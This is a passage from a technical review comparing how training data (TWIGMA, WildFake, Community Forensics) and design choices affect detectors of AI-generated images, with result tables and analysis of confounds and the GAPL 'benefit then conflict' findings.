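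Training a detector on TWIGMA means training it on some wrong labels. Chen and Zou warn that people also use the dataset's hashtags for screenshots of a generator's website and for ordinary pictures that resemble AI output, and they don't estimate how many such images there are.

TWIGMA's subject matter may be a bigger worry. The dataset is heavy on elaborate portraits, anime and pornography, and natural scenes and animals became rarer over the period. When Chen and Zou grouped a sample of images into four clusters by their CLIP features, one cluster held mainly ordinary web images from LAION, while the AI images fell into the other three. So a detector trained on TWIGMA images labelled "AI" and everyday photographs labelled "real" could do well just by recognising the subjects and styles that AI artists like.

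### Lab set against Twitter set

Konstantinidou and colleagues used TWIGMA for the most direct comparison so far, which took over 1,000 GPU hours. Their lab set has 400,000 low-resolution images. Half come from a latent diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, and half are photographs from COCO and LSUN. Their Twitter set has 600,000 TWIGMA images and 600,000 photographs from OpenImages, a public collection with both small and large pictures. They also combined the two sources in a small mix and a large mix. The small mix adds 200,000 TWIGMA images and 200,000 OpenImages photographs to the lab set, for 800,000 images in all. The large mix combines both full sets, for 1.6 million.

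The four detectors work in quite different ways:

- DMID is a ResNet-50 trained end to end, with a first layer that keeps the image at full resolution so that fine traces survive.
- RINE has a frozen encoder. It reads the output of the encoder's intermediate layers as well as the last one, and trains a small network to weigh them. For this comparison the encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.
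- SPAI first learns what the frequency spectrum of photographs is like, by filling in missing frequencies, and then flags images whose spectrum departs from that.
- NPR works on the differences between neighbouring pixels, like those in the six-pixel example of the previous section.

The test sets were Chameleon, ITW-SM and Synthbuster. Synthbuster is a lab benchmark with 1,000 images from each of nine generators and 1,000 uncompressed photographs. The table gives AUC in per cent.

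| Detector | Training set | Synthbuster | Chameleon | ITW-SM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMID | Lab | 81.26 | 54.69 | 79.96 | 71.97 |
| | Twitter | 90.27 | 82.97 | 91.55 | 88.26 |
| | Small mix | 89.23 | 77.81 | 88.04 | 85.03 |
| | Large mix | 92.40 | 83.71 | 92.26 | 89.46 |
| RINE | Lab | 95.04 | 63.94 | 83.52 | 80.83 |
| | Twitter | 97.77 | 89.03 | 97.66 | 94.82 |
| | Small mix | 99.61 | 86.51 | 97.90 | 94.67 |
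| | Large mix | 99.14 | 87.33 | 98.23 | 94.90 |
| SPAI | Lab | 93.87 | 72.28 | 78.93 | 81.69 |
| | Small mix | 98.81 | 89.38 | 97.59 | 95.26 |
| | Large mix | 97.45 | 90.21 | 98.10 | 95.25 |
| NPR | Lab | 55.95 | 53.04 | 54.85 | 54.61 |
| | Twitter | 69.79 | 60.54 | 80.00 | 70.11 |
| | Small mix | 63.51 | 63.29 | 43.59 | 56.80 |
| | Large mix | 71.31 | 56.29 | 77.54 | 68.38 |

Replacing the lab set with the Twitter set raised average AUC by 16 points for DMID, 14 for RINE and 15.5 for NPR. SPAI has no Twitter-only run, but the small mix raised its average by nearly 14 points. Konstantinidou and colleagues also ran Gemma 3, a general-purpose vision-language model, on the same images with no special training. It scored 85.01% on Chameleon and 84.04% on ITW-SM, beating all four lab-trained detectors on both sets. After training on Twitter images or a mixture, DMID, RINE and SPAI beat Gemma on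 ITW-SM, though DMID still trailed it slightly on Chameleon.

NPR's results are less reliable than the others. The study lists the same scores for NPR's Twitter-only run and, in its cropping comparison, for a run on the large mix. It also gives two averages, 68.38% and 67.48%, for what should be the same NPR configuration.

### Who gains from still more images

The large mix has twice as many images as the small one. With it, DMID's average AUC rose by 4.4 points and RINE's by 0.2, while SPAI's did not change.

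The difference probably arises because training can change more of some detectors than others. RINE's encoder is frozen, so training can only choose among features the encoder already computes. With the DINOv2 settings, the small network maps 1,024 features to 512 numbers, which takes about half a million weights in one layer. ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million, and DMID's training adjusts all of them. A few hundred thousand varied images seem to be enough to settle which features RINE uses, and another million change that choice little. An end-to-end detector can keep learning new features as long as the added images contain something new. Konstantinidou and colleagues make the same distinction between end-to-end detectors and those that rely on pretrained features. It would also explain SPAI's result, since SPAI starts from a pretrained model of real photographs.

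The choice of encoder also matters a great deal. Konstantinidou and colleagues trained RINE on the large mix with five encoders, and the average AUC ranged from 83.56% with OpenCLIP L/14 to 94.90% with DINOv2, a spread nearly as large as RINE's gain from the Twitter data. More pretraining data did not help. The original CLIP L/14 learned from 400 million captioned images and scored 91.92%, higher than OpenCLIP L/14, which learned from two billion. The team suspects that matching images to captions teaches an encoder to focus on the subject and neglect fine texture. This cannot be the full explanation, because BLIP2 also trains with language and scored 94.15%.

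NPR's average rose by 15.5 points, but only to 70%, which is lower than where the other three detectors began. Its results also vary widely between training sets. On ITW-SM, its score fell to 43.59%, worse than guessing, with the small mix, then rose to 77.54% with the large mix. Adding the lab images to the Twitter set lowered its average. NPR uses only the relations between adjacent pixels, which resizing and compression scramble, and more training images cannot restore the lost information.

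### Cropping and augmentation in the same study

Konstantinidou and colleagues also varied how the detectors crop their input and whether training used augmentation (compressing, blurring, flipping or otherwise altering the training images). They ran both comparisons on the large mix. The table shows the resulting changes in average AUC, in points, beside those from changing the training data.

| Detector | Twitter set instead of lab set | Small mix instead of lab set | Texture cropping instead of centre cropping | Augmentation instead of none |
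|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMID | +16.3 | +13.1 | +10.7 | +11.2 |
| RINE | +14.0 | +13.8 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| SPAI | no run | +13.6 | does not apply | +5.6 |
| NPR | +15.5 | +2.2 | −2.6 | +0.1 |

Texture cropping selects the parts of an image with the most fine detail, where generators tend to leave traces, whereas a centre crop of a large photograph may contain only sky. It makes ten crops from each image, and using them all would make training take almost ten times as long, so the team used one of the ten at random. SPAI doesn't need texture cropping because it already processes the whole image in patches.

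For RINE, the training data mattered far more than either of the other changes. With centre cropping, or without augmentation, RINE trained on the large mix still averaged over 91%, against 80.8% for the lab-trained version with both changes. Augmentation lowered its score on Chameleon from 92.16% to 87.33%, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the augmentations and whatever alterations Chameleon's images had undergone.

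DMID needed the large mix, texture cropping and augmentation together. With the large mix, removing either texture cropping or augmentation left it only six or seven points above the lab-trained DMID that used both. The centre-cropped version scored 63.2% on Chameleon, although it had trained on 600,000 Twitter images. A developer who trained a network on only the centres of a million shared images could easily conclude that shared images do not help.

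For the same reason, the study's headline figure, an average AUC improvement of 26.87%, doesn't measure the effect of in-the-wild data alone. It compares the original detectors with versions that combine all the changes, including the new data.

### How much of the gain comes from Twitter

The Twitter set is three times as large and contains different photographs, and these differences could also have raised the scores. Two of the three test sets are made of web material. No run holds these factors constant, so the closest thing to a control is the small mix, which combines the whole lab set with an equal amount of Twitter data.

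Size can account for only a minor part of the gain. DMID gained 4.4 points when the mix doubled in size, and ResNet-50 gained two to three points from each doubling of WildFake. Tripling a dataset is a little over one and a half doublings, so at those rates it would account for three to seven of DMID's 16 points. The evidence for RINE is more direct, because it scored almost the same with the Twitter set as with the small mix, which has only a third as many Twitter images. Konstantinidou and colleagues did not train on an 800,000-image lab set, which would have settled the matter.

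The photographs are the harder problem, because every training set that includes TWIGMA images also includes OpenImages photographs, and the lab set has none. The lab set's images are all small, while social media posts and stock photographs are often larger, so the detectors may have improved because they trained on large images, whether real or AI-generated. But large photographs alone did not make the lab-trained RINE and SPAI fail. They did well on Synthbuster, with AUCs of 95.04% and 93.87%, even though its photographs come straight from a camera and look nothing like COCO's. Synthbuster's photographs have never been processed by a website, though, so this result does not show whether OpenImages helped with the photographs in ITW-SM and Chameleon.

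Part of ITW-SM comes from X, so any benefit from overlap with the Twitter training set would appear mainly there. Training on the Twitter set improved DMID by 11.6 points on ITW-SM and 28.3 on Chameleon, which has no images from social media. RINE improved by 14.1 points on ITW-SM and 25.1 on Chameleon. Familiarity with the platform therefore explains little of the gain for these two detectors. NPR gained more on ITW-SM (25.2 points) than on Chameleon (7.5), and may well have picked up something specific to how Twitter stores files.

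The Chameleon result also counts against the idea that the detectors just learned to recognise AI art. Yan and colleagues kept only AI images that two people had mistaken for photographs, so a detector that looks for anime and fantasy portraits should have flagged few of them. The remaining images might still share subtler features of AI art, perhaps dramatic light or flawless skin. ITW-SM is weaker evidence against the AI-art explanation, because its AI images come from accounts that openly share AI work, much like TWIGMA's. Yu and colleagues also conclude from their own tests that existing in-the-wild benchmarks contain too few of the difficult fakes that circulate.

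*Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) addresses the overlap directly by training on one platform and testing on the others. Its dataset, WildRF, consists of real and AI images from Reddit, X and Facebook. This design keeps a platform's compression and resizing from helping the detector, although people may post the same picture on all three. The paper's own detector, LaDeDa, judges an image by small patches and had reached 98.9% mAP on the usual lab benchmarks. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, from largely the same group as the ITW-SM study, later ran LaDeDa trained on WildRF over nine test sets. It averaged an AUC of 64.3%, and 74.5% on ITW-SM. The RINE and SPAI versions trained on lab and Twitter images averaged 83.7% and 90.3%. Training on social media images was not enough by itself to make LaDeDa a strong detector.

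### Newer generators, and a better control

The same nine test sets also show a limit of the Twitter data. TWIGMA's last tweets date from March 2023, and one of the test sets, Echo-4o, has images from GPT-4o, whose image generator came out about two years later. On those images, RINE trained on lab and Twitter images had an AUC of 50.9%, about the same as guessing. The original RINE, with a CLIP encoder and without the Twitter images, scored 75.7%. SPAI scored 86.4%, but its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was just 60.4%. The threshold was a problem even on ITW-SM, where RINE's AUC was 96.2% but its accuracy was 81.5%.

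RINE's scores in this later comparison differ somewhat from its earlier ones. It scored 90.9% on Synthbuster, but what is supposed to be the same version had scored at least 99.1%. SPAI's scores are almost the same as before.

Another comparison in the follow-up work comes closer to isolating the effect of shared images. The team took the RINE that had been trained on lab and Twitter images and continued its training in different ways. One version got 2,884 AI images extracted from fact-checking articles, plus regions cut out of those images. Another got 4,880 images that the team had generated with 19 recent models. For both versions, the team selected the photographs that most resembled the AI images from the same pool of 213,674 pictures from news sites and news accounts. The continued training also included a 5% sample of the older data, to preserve what the detector had learned from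 it.

The table averages the results over two groups of test sets. The first group has four sets of shared images or images processed to resemble them (Chameleon, ITW-SM, Deepfake-Eval and MediaEval). The second has five sets made with known generators, including Echo-4o and Synthbuster. Each cell gives AUC, then accuracy, in per cent.

| Further training on | Shared images | Images from known generators |
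|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.5 / 78.3 | 79.0 / 67.9 |
| Fact-check images | 91.3 / 81.2 | 86.0 / 75.0 |
| Images the team generated | 90.2 / 76.9 | 90.2 / 79.6 |
| Both | 91.0 / 79.6 | 91.0 / 81.3 |

The fact-check images helped more on shared images, and the generated ones helped more on known generators. The team reads this as a reason to use both. On shared images the two differ by 4.3 points of accuracy but only 1.1 points of AUC, so most of the difference comes from where the scores fall relative to the threshold, not from how well the detector ranks the images. With the photographs drawn from one pool, shared AI images beat generated ones by much less than the earlier 14 points for RINE. However, this detector had already trained on at least 200,000 Twitter images and may have had little left to learn from sharing. The second column is also biased towards the generated images, because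 one of its five test sets comes from the same 19 models.

Surprisingly, fewer than 3,000 fact-check images raised RINE's AUC on Echo-4o from 50.9% to 67.5%, probably because some images in the 2025 fact-checks came from GPT-4o. The 5% sample of old data was essential. When the team left it out and trained on both new sets, RINE's AUC reached 98.7% on Echo-4o but fell from 88.2% to 78.9% on Chameleon.

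## Community Forensics: training on 4,803 image generators

People seldom record which model made the images they post, so WildFake and TWIGMA do not show whether detectors benefit from training on shared images as such or on a greater variety of generators. To avoid this problem, Park and Owens made the images themselves. Their dataset, Community Forensics, has 2.7 million AI images from 4,803 generators, about 34 times as many generators as RED140, the largest earlier collection. Every image is labelled with its generator, so they could vary the number of generators in a training set while keeping the number of images fixed. They call WildFake's approach complementary to theirs. WildFake captures what users share, but its generators cannot always be identified, which makes experiments on it harder to interpret.

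Nobody posted these images online, so augmentation is the only thing that prepares a detector trained on them for the compression and resizing that posting causes.

### Thousands of hobbyist models and a few dozen others

Most of the generators come from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Park and Owens wrote a program that went through the site's text-to-image models in order of popularity, using only those that run on one common software library. It generated about 403 images with each of 4,763 models and recorded settings such as the number of denoising steps. All the models appear to be latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed representation and then decode it into pixels. Many are versions of Stable Diffusion adapted to a subject or style.

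Park and Owens picked 19 more models by hand to add other designs, and took about 40,700 images from each. Twelve are GANs, three are diffusion models that work directly on pixels, three are latent diffusion models, and one is an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece. These 19 models are 0.4% of the training generators but supply 29% of the AI training images.

The last 21 generators appear only in the test set, which has about 26,000 AI images. Park and Owens classify eleven of them as commercial models, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney V6, Imagen 3 and two versions of FLUX.1. The remaining ten are other open models.

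The text prompts are captions of photographs, some from the original collections and some written by BLIP, a captioning model. For example, a community model called Dungeons-and-Diffusion got the prompt "common toad encountered during amphibian survey". Using captions keeps the subjects of the AI images close to those of the photographs, so a detector can't do well just by recognising anime, as it might with TWIGMA. But the images are therefore not what hobbyists would have made with the same models.

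The photographs come from eleven existing collections, with LAION and ImageNet supplying about four fifths of them. The training set has 5.4 million images, half of them photographs and half AI images. Park and Owens kept photographs in their original format and saved nearly all AI images as PNG files, to avoid adding artefacts. But GenImage also pairs JPEG photographs with PNG AI images, and Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors exploited this difference in format.

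The training program applies heavy augmentation to both photographs and AI images, which should make compression a much weaker clue to whether an image is AI-generated. For each type of alteration, such as JPEG compression, resizing, cropping, rotation, shearing or padding, it draws a random number of repetitions, then applies them all in random order. The resulting detectors withstood blur, compression and resizing better than the older ones that Park and Owens tested, though this may be due more to the augmentation than to the 4,803 generators.

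### A smaller lead in accuracy than in variety

Park and Owens trained ViT-S, a small transformer pretrained on captioned web images and ImageNet, on the whole dataset. One version takes 224 by 224 pixel images and the other 384 by 384. The comparison includes three released detectors: CNNSpot and UnivFD, both trained on ProGAN images, and a ResNet-50 trained on GenImage. Each table cell gives mAP, then accuracy, in per cent.

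| Detector | CNNSpot's test set | UnivFD's test set | Synthbuster | GenImage | Own set, comprehensive | Own set, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 89.7 / 71.4 | 69.6 / 52.7 | 51.6 / 50.8 | 64.2 / 53.3 | 53.5 / 50.9 | 60.0 / 51.7 |
| UnivFD | 93.9 / 79.1 | 95.7 / 82.1 | 62.0 / 53.2 | 79.7 / 64.1 | 63.0 / 54.3 | 65.6 / 54.8 |
| GenImage ResNet-50 | 92.9 / 79.5 | 98.4 / 96.6 | 81.3 / 71.9 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 93.8 / 85.7 | 96.8 / 88.6 |
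| Community Forensics, 224 | 96.4 / 87.3 | 99.1 / 95.0 | 90.4 / 81.8 | 99.0 / 94.6 | 97.9 / 89.5 | 97.7 / 88.8 |
| Community Forensics, 384 | 96.7 / 90.1 | 99.6 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 90.8 | 99.8 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 92.5 | 99.4 / 91.2 |

The last two columns use the same AI images. The comprehensive set pairs them with the photographs whose captions served as prompts, and the public set pairs them with photographs from COCO and the face dataset FFHQ, because their licences allow redistribution.

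ProGAN-trained detectors perform close to chance on most of these sets, so a detector trained on GenImage is the more useful comparison. At the same input size, the Community Forensics detector is 89.5% accurate on the comprehensive set, against 85.7% for the GenImage one. A revised version of the paper reports lower figures, 86.1% and 81.8%, with a similar gap. On the public set the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, and on UnivFD's test set GenImage is ahead by 1.6. The gains are larger on CNNSpot's test set (7.8 points) and Synthbuster (9.9), neither of which Park and Owens built. So training on thousands of generators instead of eight helped, but the gain varied a lot between tests.

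Some of the gain may also come from factors other than the training data. The GenImage detector is a ResNet-50, while the Community Forensics detector is a transformer with more pretraining and Park and Owens's own augmentation. They also trained a ViT and a ConvNeXt on each of the Community Forensics, GenImage and CNNSpot datasets using the same procedure, and the two performed about equally well for each dataset. The choice between those two probably doesn't matter, but neither is the ResNet-50 in the table. Increasing the input size from 224 to 384 pixels added 9 points on Synthbuster, nearly as much as changing the training data.

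### More generators with the same number of images

To isolate the effect of the number of generators, Park and Owens trained detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 community models, keeping the training set at 100,000 images. For each number of models, they averaged the results over ten random selections.

Detection improved steadily as the number of training generators rose to about 1,000, then levelled off. It improved most on GANs and pixel diffusion models, although all the training generators were latent diffusion models. A likely reason is that a detector trained on three generators can do well by learning marks specific to those three. With a thousand generators, each one's marks help to classify only a small share of the training images, so training favours traces that many generators share, some of which may also appear in other families.

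The design may confound the number of generators with the number of distinct images. The dataset holds about 403 images per community model, so three models supply only about 1,200 AI images. To reach 100,000, Park and Owens must have generated extra images for the small selections or used the same ones many times, and it is unclear which. If they repeated images, the gains up to one or two hundred models come partly from having more distinct images. Gains beyond that point would still be due to the generators.

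Another experiment varied the number of training images instead, drawing them from either the 10 most downloaded community models or 1,000 random ones. Accuracy and mAP rose with more images but began to plateau at roughly 27,000, about 1% of the full dataset. Training on the 1,000 models gave better results at every size. This comparison isolates the effect of the number of models less well than the one that selected all its models at random, because popular models may also differ from random ones in other ways, such as being the base models that hobbyists start from.

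The early plateau differs from the result in WildFake, where ResNet-50 was still improving at nearly 3 million images. The networks and test sets differ, and an extensively pretrained transformer probably needs fewer examples. Park and Owens also limited these runs to 3,000 training steps to save computing, against 52,000 for the main detectors. At 512 images per step, that is still about 1.5 million images processed, or more than 50 passes over a set of 27,000, so the short runs are unlikely to have caused the plateau.

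In Park and Owens's experiments, detector performance levels off as generators are added but does not fall. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, later found conditions under which adding generators made detectors worse.

### Different designs count for more than numbers

If training on 3,333 relatives of Stable Diffusion is hardly better than training on 1,000, adding models with other designs may help more than adding more relatives. Park and Owens compared detectors trained on the 1.9 million images from the 4,763 community models, on the 774,000 from the 19 hand-picked models, and on both together. They tested the detectors on images from the commercial models.

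Detectors trained on the 19 hand-picked models did better than those trained on the larger set of generators, with well under half the images and a tiny fraction of the generators. Training on both sets did better still. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone building a training set, and it makes "4,803 generators" a slightly misleading description of what the dataset offers. Latent diffusion models account for 99.67% of the training generators but 73% of the images, because Park and Owens sampled the hand-picked models so heavily. A set with 403 images from every model would have been almost entirely latent diffusion.

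It also fits the WildFake experiments, where DiffusionDB, with its single family of generators, made the worst training set.

### Frozen encoders and matched photographs

Many detectors use a frozen encoder because a detector that can change all its weights is thought to overfit to the quirks of its training generators. Park and Owens trained ViT and ConvNeXt on Community Forensics with and without freezing, and freezing lowered performance for both. With thousands of generators there are fewer quirks to overfit to, so freezing offers less protection, but it still prevents the detector from learning new features.

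That doesn't necessarily contradict the previous section, where RINE, with its frozen encoder, did better than the end-to-end DMID on the same data. The two detectors use different networks, and a good frozen encoder can outperform a weaker one trained end to end, even if training would have improved the good one too.

*FiSeR* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested five encoders before and after training them on WildFake. The test before training compared each encoder's output for a test image with its output for WildFake images. Training raised AUC for all five on both AIGIBench and Chameleon. DINOv2, for example, went from 85.5% to 95.1% on AIGIBench and from 80.8% to 92.8% on Chameleon.

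Park and Owens also tested the common advice to match the subjects of photographs and AI images so that a detector can't use the subject as a clue. They generated AI images from the captions of two groups of photographs, one from LAION and the other combining ImageNet, COCO and four smaller collections. They then trained detectors on matched and mismatched groups of photographs and AI images, and found only marginal differences.

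This result covers only loose matching, where a photograph and an AI image share a caption but may look quite different. Both groups of photographs are also broad, so even the mismatched pairs probably overlapped a good deal in subject. The result therefore doesn't reduce the concern about a set like TWIGMA, where the AI images and the photographs clearly show different things.

### Variety and the threshold

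The gap in accuracy between detectors trained on 10 popular generators and those trained on 1,000 random ones was clearly wider than the gap in mAP. Since mAP measures only how well a detector ranks images, Park and Owens suggest that a variety of generators may be crucial for setting the right threshold.

The formula from Yang and colleagues shows how this could work. It puts the error in the detector's log odds, for an image x from a new generator, at about

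Δ(x) = log [P_new(x) / P_train(x)],

which compares how common such an image is in the new generator's output and among the AI training images. Suppose a share q of the AI training images comes from generators that behave just like the new one. Then P_train(x) is at least q × P_new(x), and so

Δ(x) ≤ log (1/q).

With q at 5%, the log odds are too low by at most log 20, or about 3. An ideal detector would then still flag every image whose true probability of being AI-generated is above 95%. If nothing in training resembles the new generator, Δ has no upper limit.

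Adding generators to the training set makes it less likely that a kind of generator is missing. If 5% of community models share some trait, a random selection of 10 models misses it 60% of the time, and a selection of 100 misses it 0.6% of the time. For a trait found in one model in 500, the chance of missing it is about 14% with 1,000 models and 0.1% with 3,333. By then the selection already includes most of the common traits, which would produce a levelling-off like the one Park and Owens found. Adding more latent diffusion models cannot supply a trait that none of them has. Real detectors only approximate these odds, so the arithmetic explains the shape of the result at best.

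The accuracy gap may be wider simply because mAP has little room to differ between detectors when it is near 100%, while accuracy still has plenty. The comparison with GenImage also does not consistently support the threshold explanation. Community Forensics gained more accuracy than mAP on CNNSpot's test set, but about the same amount of each on Synthbuster and the comprehensive set.

Training on many generators has not removed the problem. On UnivFD's test set, the 224-pixel detector had a higher mAP (99.1%, against 98.4% for GenImage) but a lower accuracy. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026) reports the same pattern for a much stronger commercial detector. Its mean accuracy on the comprehensive set is 98.17%, 8.87 points above the 384-pixel Community Forensics detector, and its mAP is 99.92%. Most of its remaining errors are AI images that score below 0.5.

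### How the training carries over to posted images

Park and Owens did not test on images from social media or art sites, but others have since done so. Qin and colleagues ran the released Community Forensics detector on six benchmarks, where it averaged 86.9% accuracy, higher than any other existing detector they tried. Some of their scores are lower than Park and Owens's own. On GenImage, they measured 84.0%, against 94.6% and 95.7% for the two versions in the original table. Different test images or resizing could explain this, but an 11-point gap on a standard benchmark is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between detectors.

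The detector scored 77.5% on Chameleon, compared with 65.8% for AIDE trained on all of GenImage and 57.1% for a program that labels everything real. DRCT, trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 alone, did slightly better, at 79.8%. But DRCT scored 50.0% on CNNSpot's test images and 49.6% on Community Forensics's, no better than guessing. The Community Forensics detector scored at least 77% on all six sets. Its training data seems to have prevented catastrophic failures, at least on these benchmarks.

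Chameleon scores are also inflated because the dataset's photographs and AI images differ in size and compression. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that all 14,863 photographs are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 AI images is. The photographs also share the same JPEG quality setting, 75. A one-line program that checks the width would get an almost perfect score. Detectors trained on other data could not have learned that rule, but many have learned to associate small or compressed files with photographs, which would help them here. When the researchers cropped, resized and compressed the AI images to match the photographs, every detector they tested got worse, and SimLBR fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. The Chameleon gains of the Twitter-trained detectors in the previous section may also shrink on the corrected version.

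Zhang and colleagues make the most direct comparison between training on community generators and training on a collection that includes shared images. They trained the same detectors once on WildFake and once on Community Forensics, then tested both versions on several benchmarks. The table shows the average AUC, in per cent, of eleven published detector designs. It leaves out FreqNet because its scores on two different test sets are identical to the last digit, probably through a copying error.

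| Test set | Trained on WildFake | Trained on Community Forensics |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Community Forensics | 81.4 | 76.3 |
| Chameleon | 65.6 | 68.7 |
| AIGIBench | 65.3 | 64.4 |

Neither training set has a clear advantage, and with either one the average detector does little better than guessing on the two hardest benchmarks. The oddest result is in the second row, where detectors trained on WildFake ranked Community Forensics's test images better than detectors trained on Community Forensics did. WildFake may have some advantage because it includes images from Midjourney, one of the test generators, while Community Forensics's training set includes images from none of them. Zhang and colleagues also used the same augmentation as AIGIBench, not Park and Owens's heavier version, and trained some of the networks from scratch. Community Forensics, which consists of clean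 PNG files, may depend more on heavy augmentation than WildFake does, since some of WildFake's images have already been through a website.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of photographs. At that threshold, ResNet-50 trained on Community Forensics caught none of Chameleon's AI images, and LASTED, the best of the published designs, caught 50.0%. For ResNet-50 to catch any of those images, the threshold would have to be one that wrongly flagged at least 5% of photographs. When Yang and colleagues recalibrated nine detectors on Chameleon, moving the threshold raised accuracy by up to 10%, but the scores of real and AI images overlapped too much for a simple shift to fix the remaining errors.

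FiSeR, the detector that Zhang and colleagues designed, did far better when trained on the same Community Forensics data, with an AUC of 93.8% on AIGIBench and 96.4% on Chameleon. It fine-tunes all the weights of DINOv3, a large pretrained encoder, so that the encoder's outputs are close together for images of the same class and far apart for images of different classes. It does this at two levels, separating photographs from AI images and separating AI images by generator.

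The second level requires knowing which generator made each image. Zhang and colleagues measured its value on WildFake, where dropping it lowered AUC from 98.0% to 88.8% on AIGIBench and from 96.4% to 90.1% on Chameleon. Researchers who generate their own images already have these labels, while a collection like TWIGMA has at best a hashtag to identify the generator. This is an advantage of sampling from wild generators over collecting wild images, but Park and Owens's detectors did not use the labels.

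### Where the detector is blind

Park and Owens examined what their detector had learned by using the output of its second-to-last layer to find the five training images most similar to each test image. They then guessed the type of generator from the majority among those five. The guess was correct for 93% of GAN images and 95% of latent diffusion images, though none of these came from a generator in the training set. The method matched photographs to other photographs 99% of the time.

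For pixel diffusion models, only three of which are in the training set, the guess was right for 26% of images, and 52% were matched to photographs. The results for commercial models are more worrying because these models produce many of the images people see. Their images most often resembled latent diffusion output (40%), but 36% were closest to photographs. The detector does not classify images this way, so these are not its error rates, but they suggest which images it is likely to miss, particularly those from commercial models, which nobody can download and sample by the thousand.

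Park and Owens name the dataset's dependence on Stable Diffusion derivatives as a limitation and suggest adding more GANs and autoregressive models. They do not intend the dataset for training classifiers that are applied directly to images in the wild, and they consider the error rates still too high for many important uses. Their best detector misclassified about one in 13 images in their own test set, none of which had been through a social media site. They warn that such errors could lead to someone being falsely accused of faking an image or to misinformation being certified as real.

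## When more generators stop helping: the GAPL experiments

Park and Owens's detectors stopped improving at about 1,000 generators, but adding more did not make them worse. Qin and colleagues, in a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, argue that many detectors do get worse. In the pattern they call "benefit then conflict", training on images from a few generators helps a detector, but adding images from many more makes AI images and photographs harder to tell apart, until accuracy falls. They designed their own detector, GAPL (Generator-Aware Prototype Learning), to benefit from more generators without this loss of accuracy.

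The GAPL results seem to contradict Community Forensics mostly because the two groups tested different things, although part of the evidence uses the same images.

### The same number of images from more and more generators

Qin and colleagues built five training sets. Four of them pair 8,000 ImageNet photographs with 8,000 AI images from GenImage. The first takes all its AI images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the second adds BigGAN, the third adds VQDM and GLIDE, and the fourth uses all eight generators. Since the number of AI images stays at 8,000, each generator contributes fewer as more are added, from eight per ImageNet category in the first set to one in the fourth. The fifth set has two images from each training generator in Community Forensics, about 9,000 in all, plus 8,000 photographs.

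The GAPL paper trained two detectors on each training set, one end to end and one with a frozen CLIP encoder. It measured accuracy at the 0.5 threshold and the Fisher ratio, which shows how cleanly the two classes separate. Both measures fell as the sets became more varied. The end-to-end detectors generally did better, especially on the most varied sets.

So this experiment shows the conflict but not the benefit. It is also a rough test of how the number of generators matters. The team used one fixed list of generators for each size, while Park and Owens averaged ten random selections, so part of each drop could come from the particular generators added. The fifth set also changes the subjects of the images, because Park and Owens prompted their generators with captions instead of ImageNet category labels.

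### Why mixing generators spreads the features out

The paper's explanation starts from the law of total variance. Let X be the features that an encoder computes for an AI image, and G the generator that made it. Then

Var(X) = E_G[Var(X | G)] + Var_G[E(X | G)].

The first term is the average spread of images within one generator. The second is the spread between the generators' average images. It is zero if there is only one generator, and photographs have no such term. To check this, the team summed the squared distances of all features from their mean. For AI images this sum rose steadily from one generator to eight, while for photographs it hardly changed. In the fifth set it was still clearly higher for AI images.

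However, the spread should level off as generators are added. If n generators are a random sample from a large population whose average images have variance V, and each supplies an equal share of the images, the expected second term of the formula is V(1 − 1/n), which is half of V for two generators, seven eighths for eight, and almost all of it for a thousand. On this account, the first eight generators should do most of the damage.

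A wider spread need not make the classes harder to separate, which is why the team also used the Fisher ratio. It projects all the features onto a line with direction w and compares the gap between the two classes with the spread inside them:

J(w) = (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w).

S_b is computed from the difference between the average photograph and the average AI image, and S_w from the scatter of each class around its own average. The direction with the highest J is proportional to S_w⁻¹(μ₀ − μ₁), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two averages.

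When one class is a mixture, even this ratio can fall while the classes become easier to separate. Suppose each image has a single feature, which averages 0 for photographs and 4 for one generator's images, with variance 1 in both. Then J = 4²/(1 + 1) = 8. Now let half of the AI images come from a second generator that averages 8, also with variance 1. The AI average becomes 6 and the variance 5, so J falls to 6²/(1 + 5) = 6. Yet the second generator's images are easier to tell from photographs than the first's, and a threshold of 2 makes fewer mistakes on the mixture than it did on the first generator alone. The falling accuracy is therefore better evidence than the ratio that the task became harder.

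### A harder task is not worse generalisation

Qin and colleagues measured both quantities on held-out images from the same mixture that each detector was trained on. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was tested only on more Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, while the one trained on thousands of generators was tested on images from all of them. The GenImage results had already shown that a high score on images from the training generator is weak evidence that a detector will work on new generators.

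| | Qin and colleagues | Park and Owens |
|---|---|---|
| Images in each training set | about 16,000 | 100,000 |
| Generators | 1, 2, 4, 8, thousands | 3 to 3,333 |
| Tested on | new images from the training generators | generators absent from training |
| Weights trained | all, or only a classifier on CLIP | all |
| Result as generators increase | accuracy falls | accuracy rises, then levels off |

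Both results can be right, because a detector trained on more generators can make more mistakes on its own varied mixture and still do better on generators it wasn't trained on.

Like Park and Owens, Qin and colleagues got worse results with a frozen encoder: Fisher ratios were lower with frozen CLIP. When they plotted CLIP's features, a simple boundary could separate one generator's images from photographs, but images from thousands of generators overlapped with the photographs. Training only the classifier cannot remove that overlap.

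There is also some evidence that training on more generators can make a detector worse on other kinds of generator. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) trained a detector called MAFL on a growing number of GAN types. It got better at detecting GAN images but much worse at detecting images from diffusion models. In the same work, however, training on two generators beat training on one, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 with VQDM did especially well. The harm seems to come from adding more generators of the same family, but this doesn't always happen. Park and Owens added only latent diffusion models, and their detector improved on GANs.

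### How GAPL works

GAPL describes every image, whichever generator made it, as a mixture of the same few patterns. Training has two stages.

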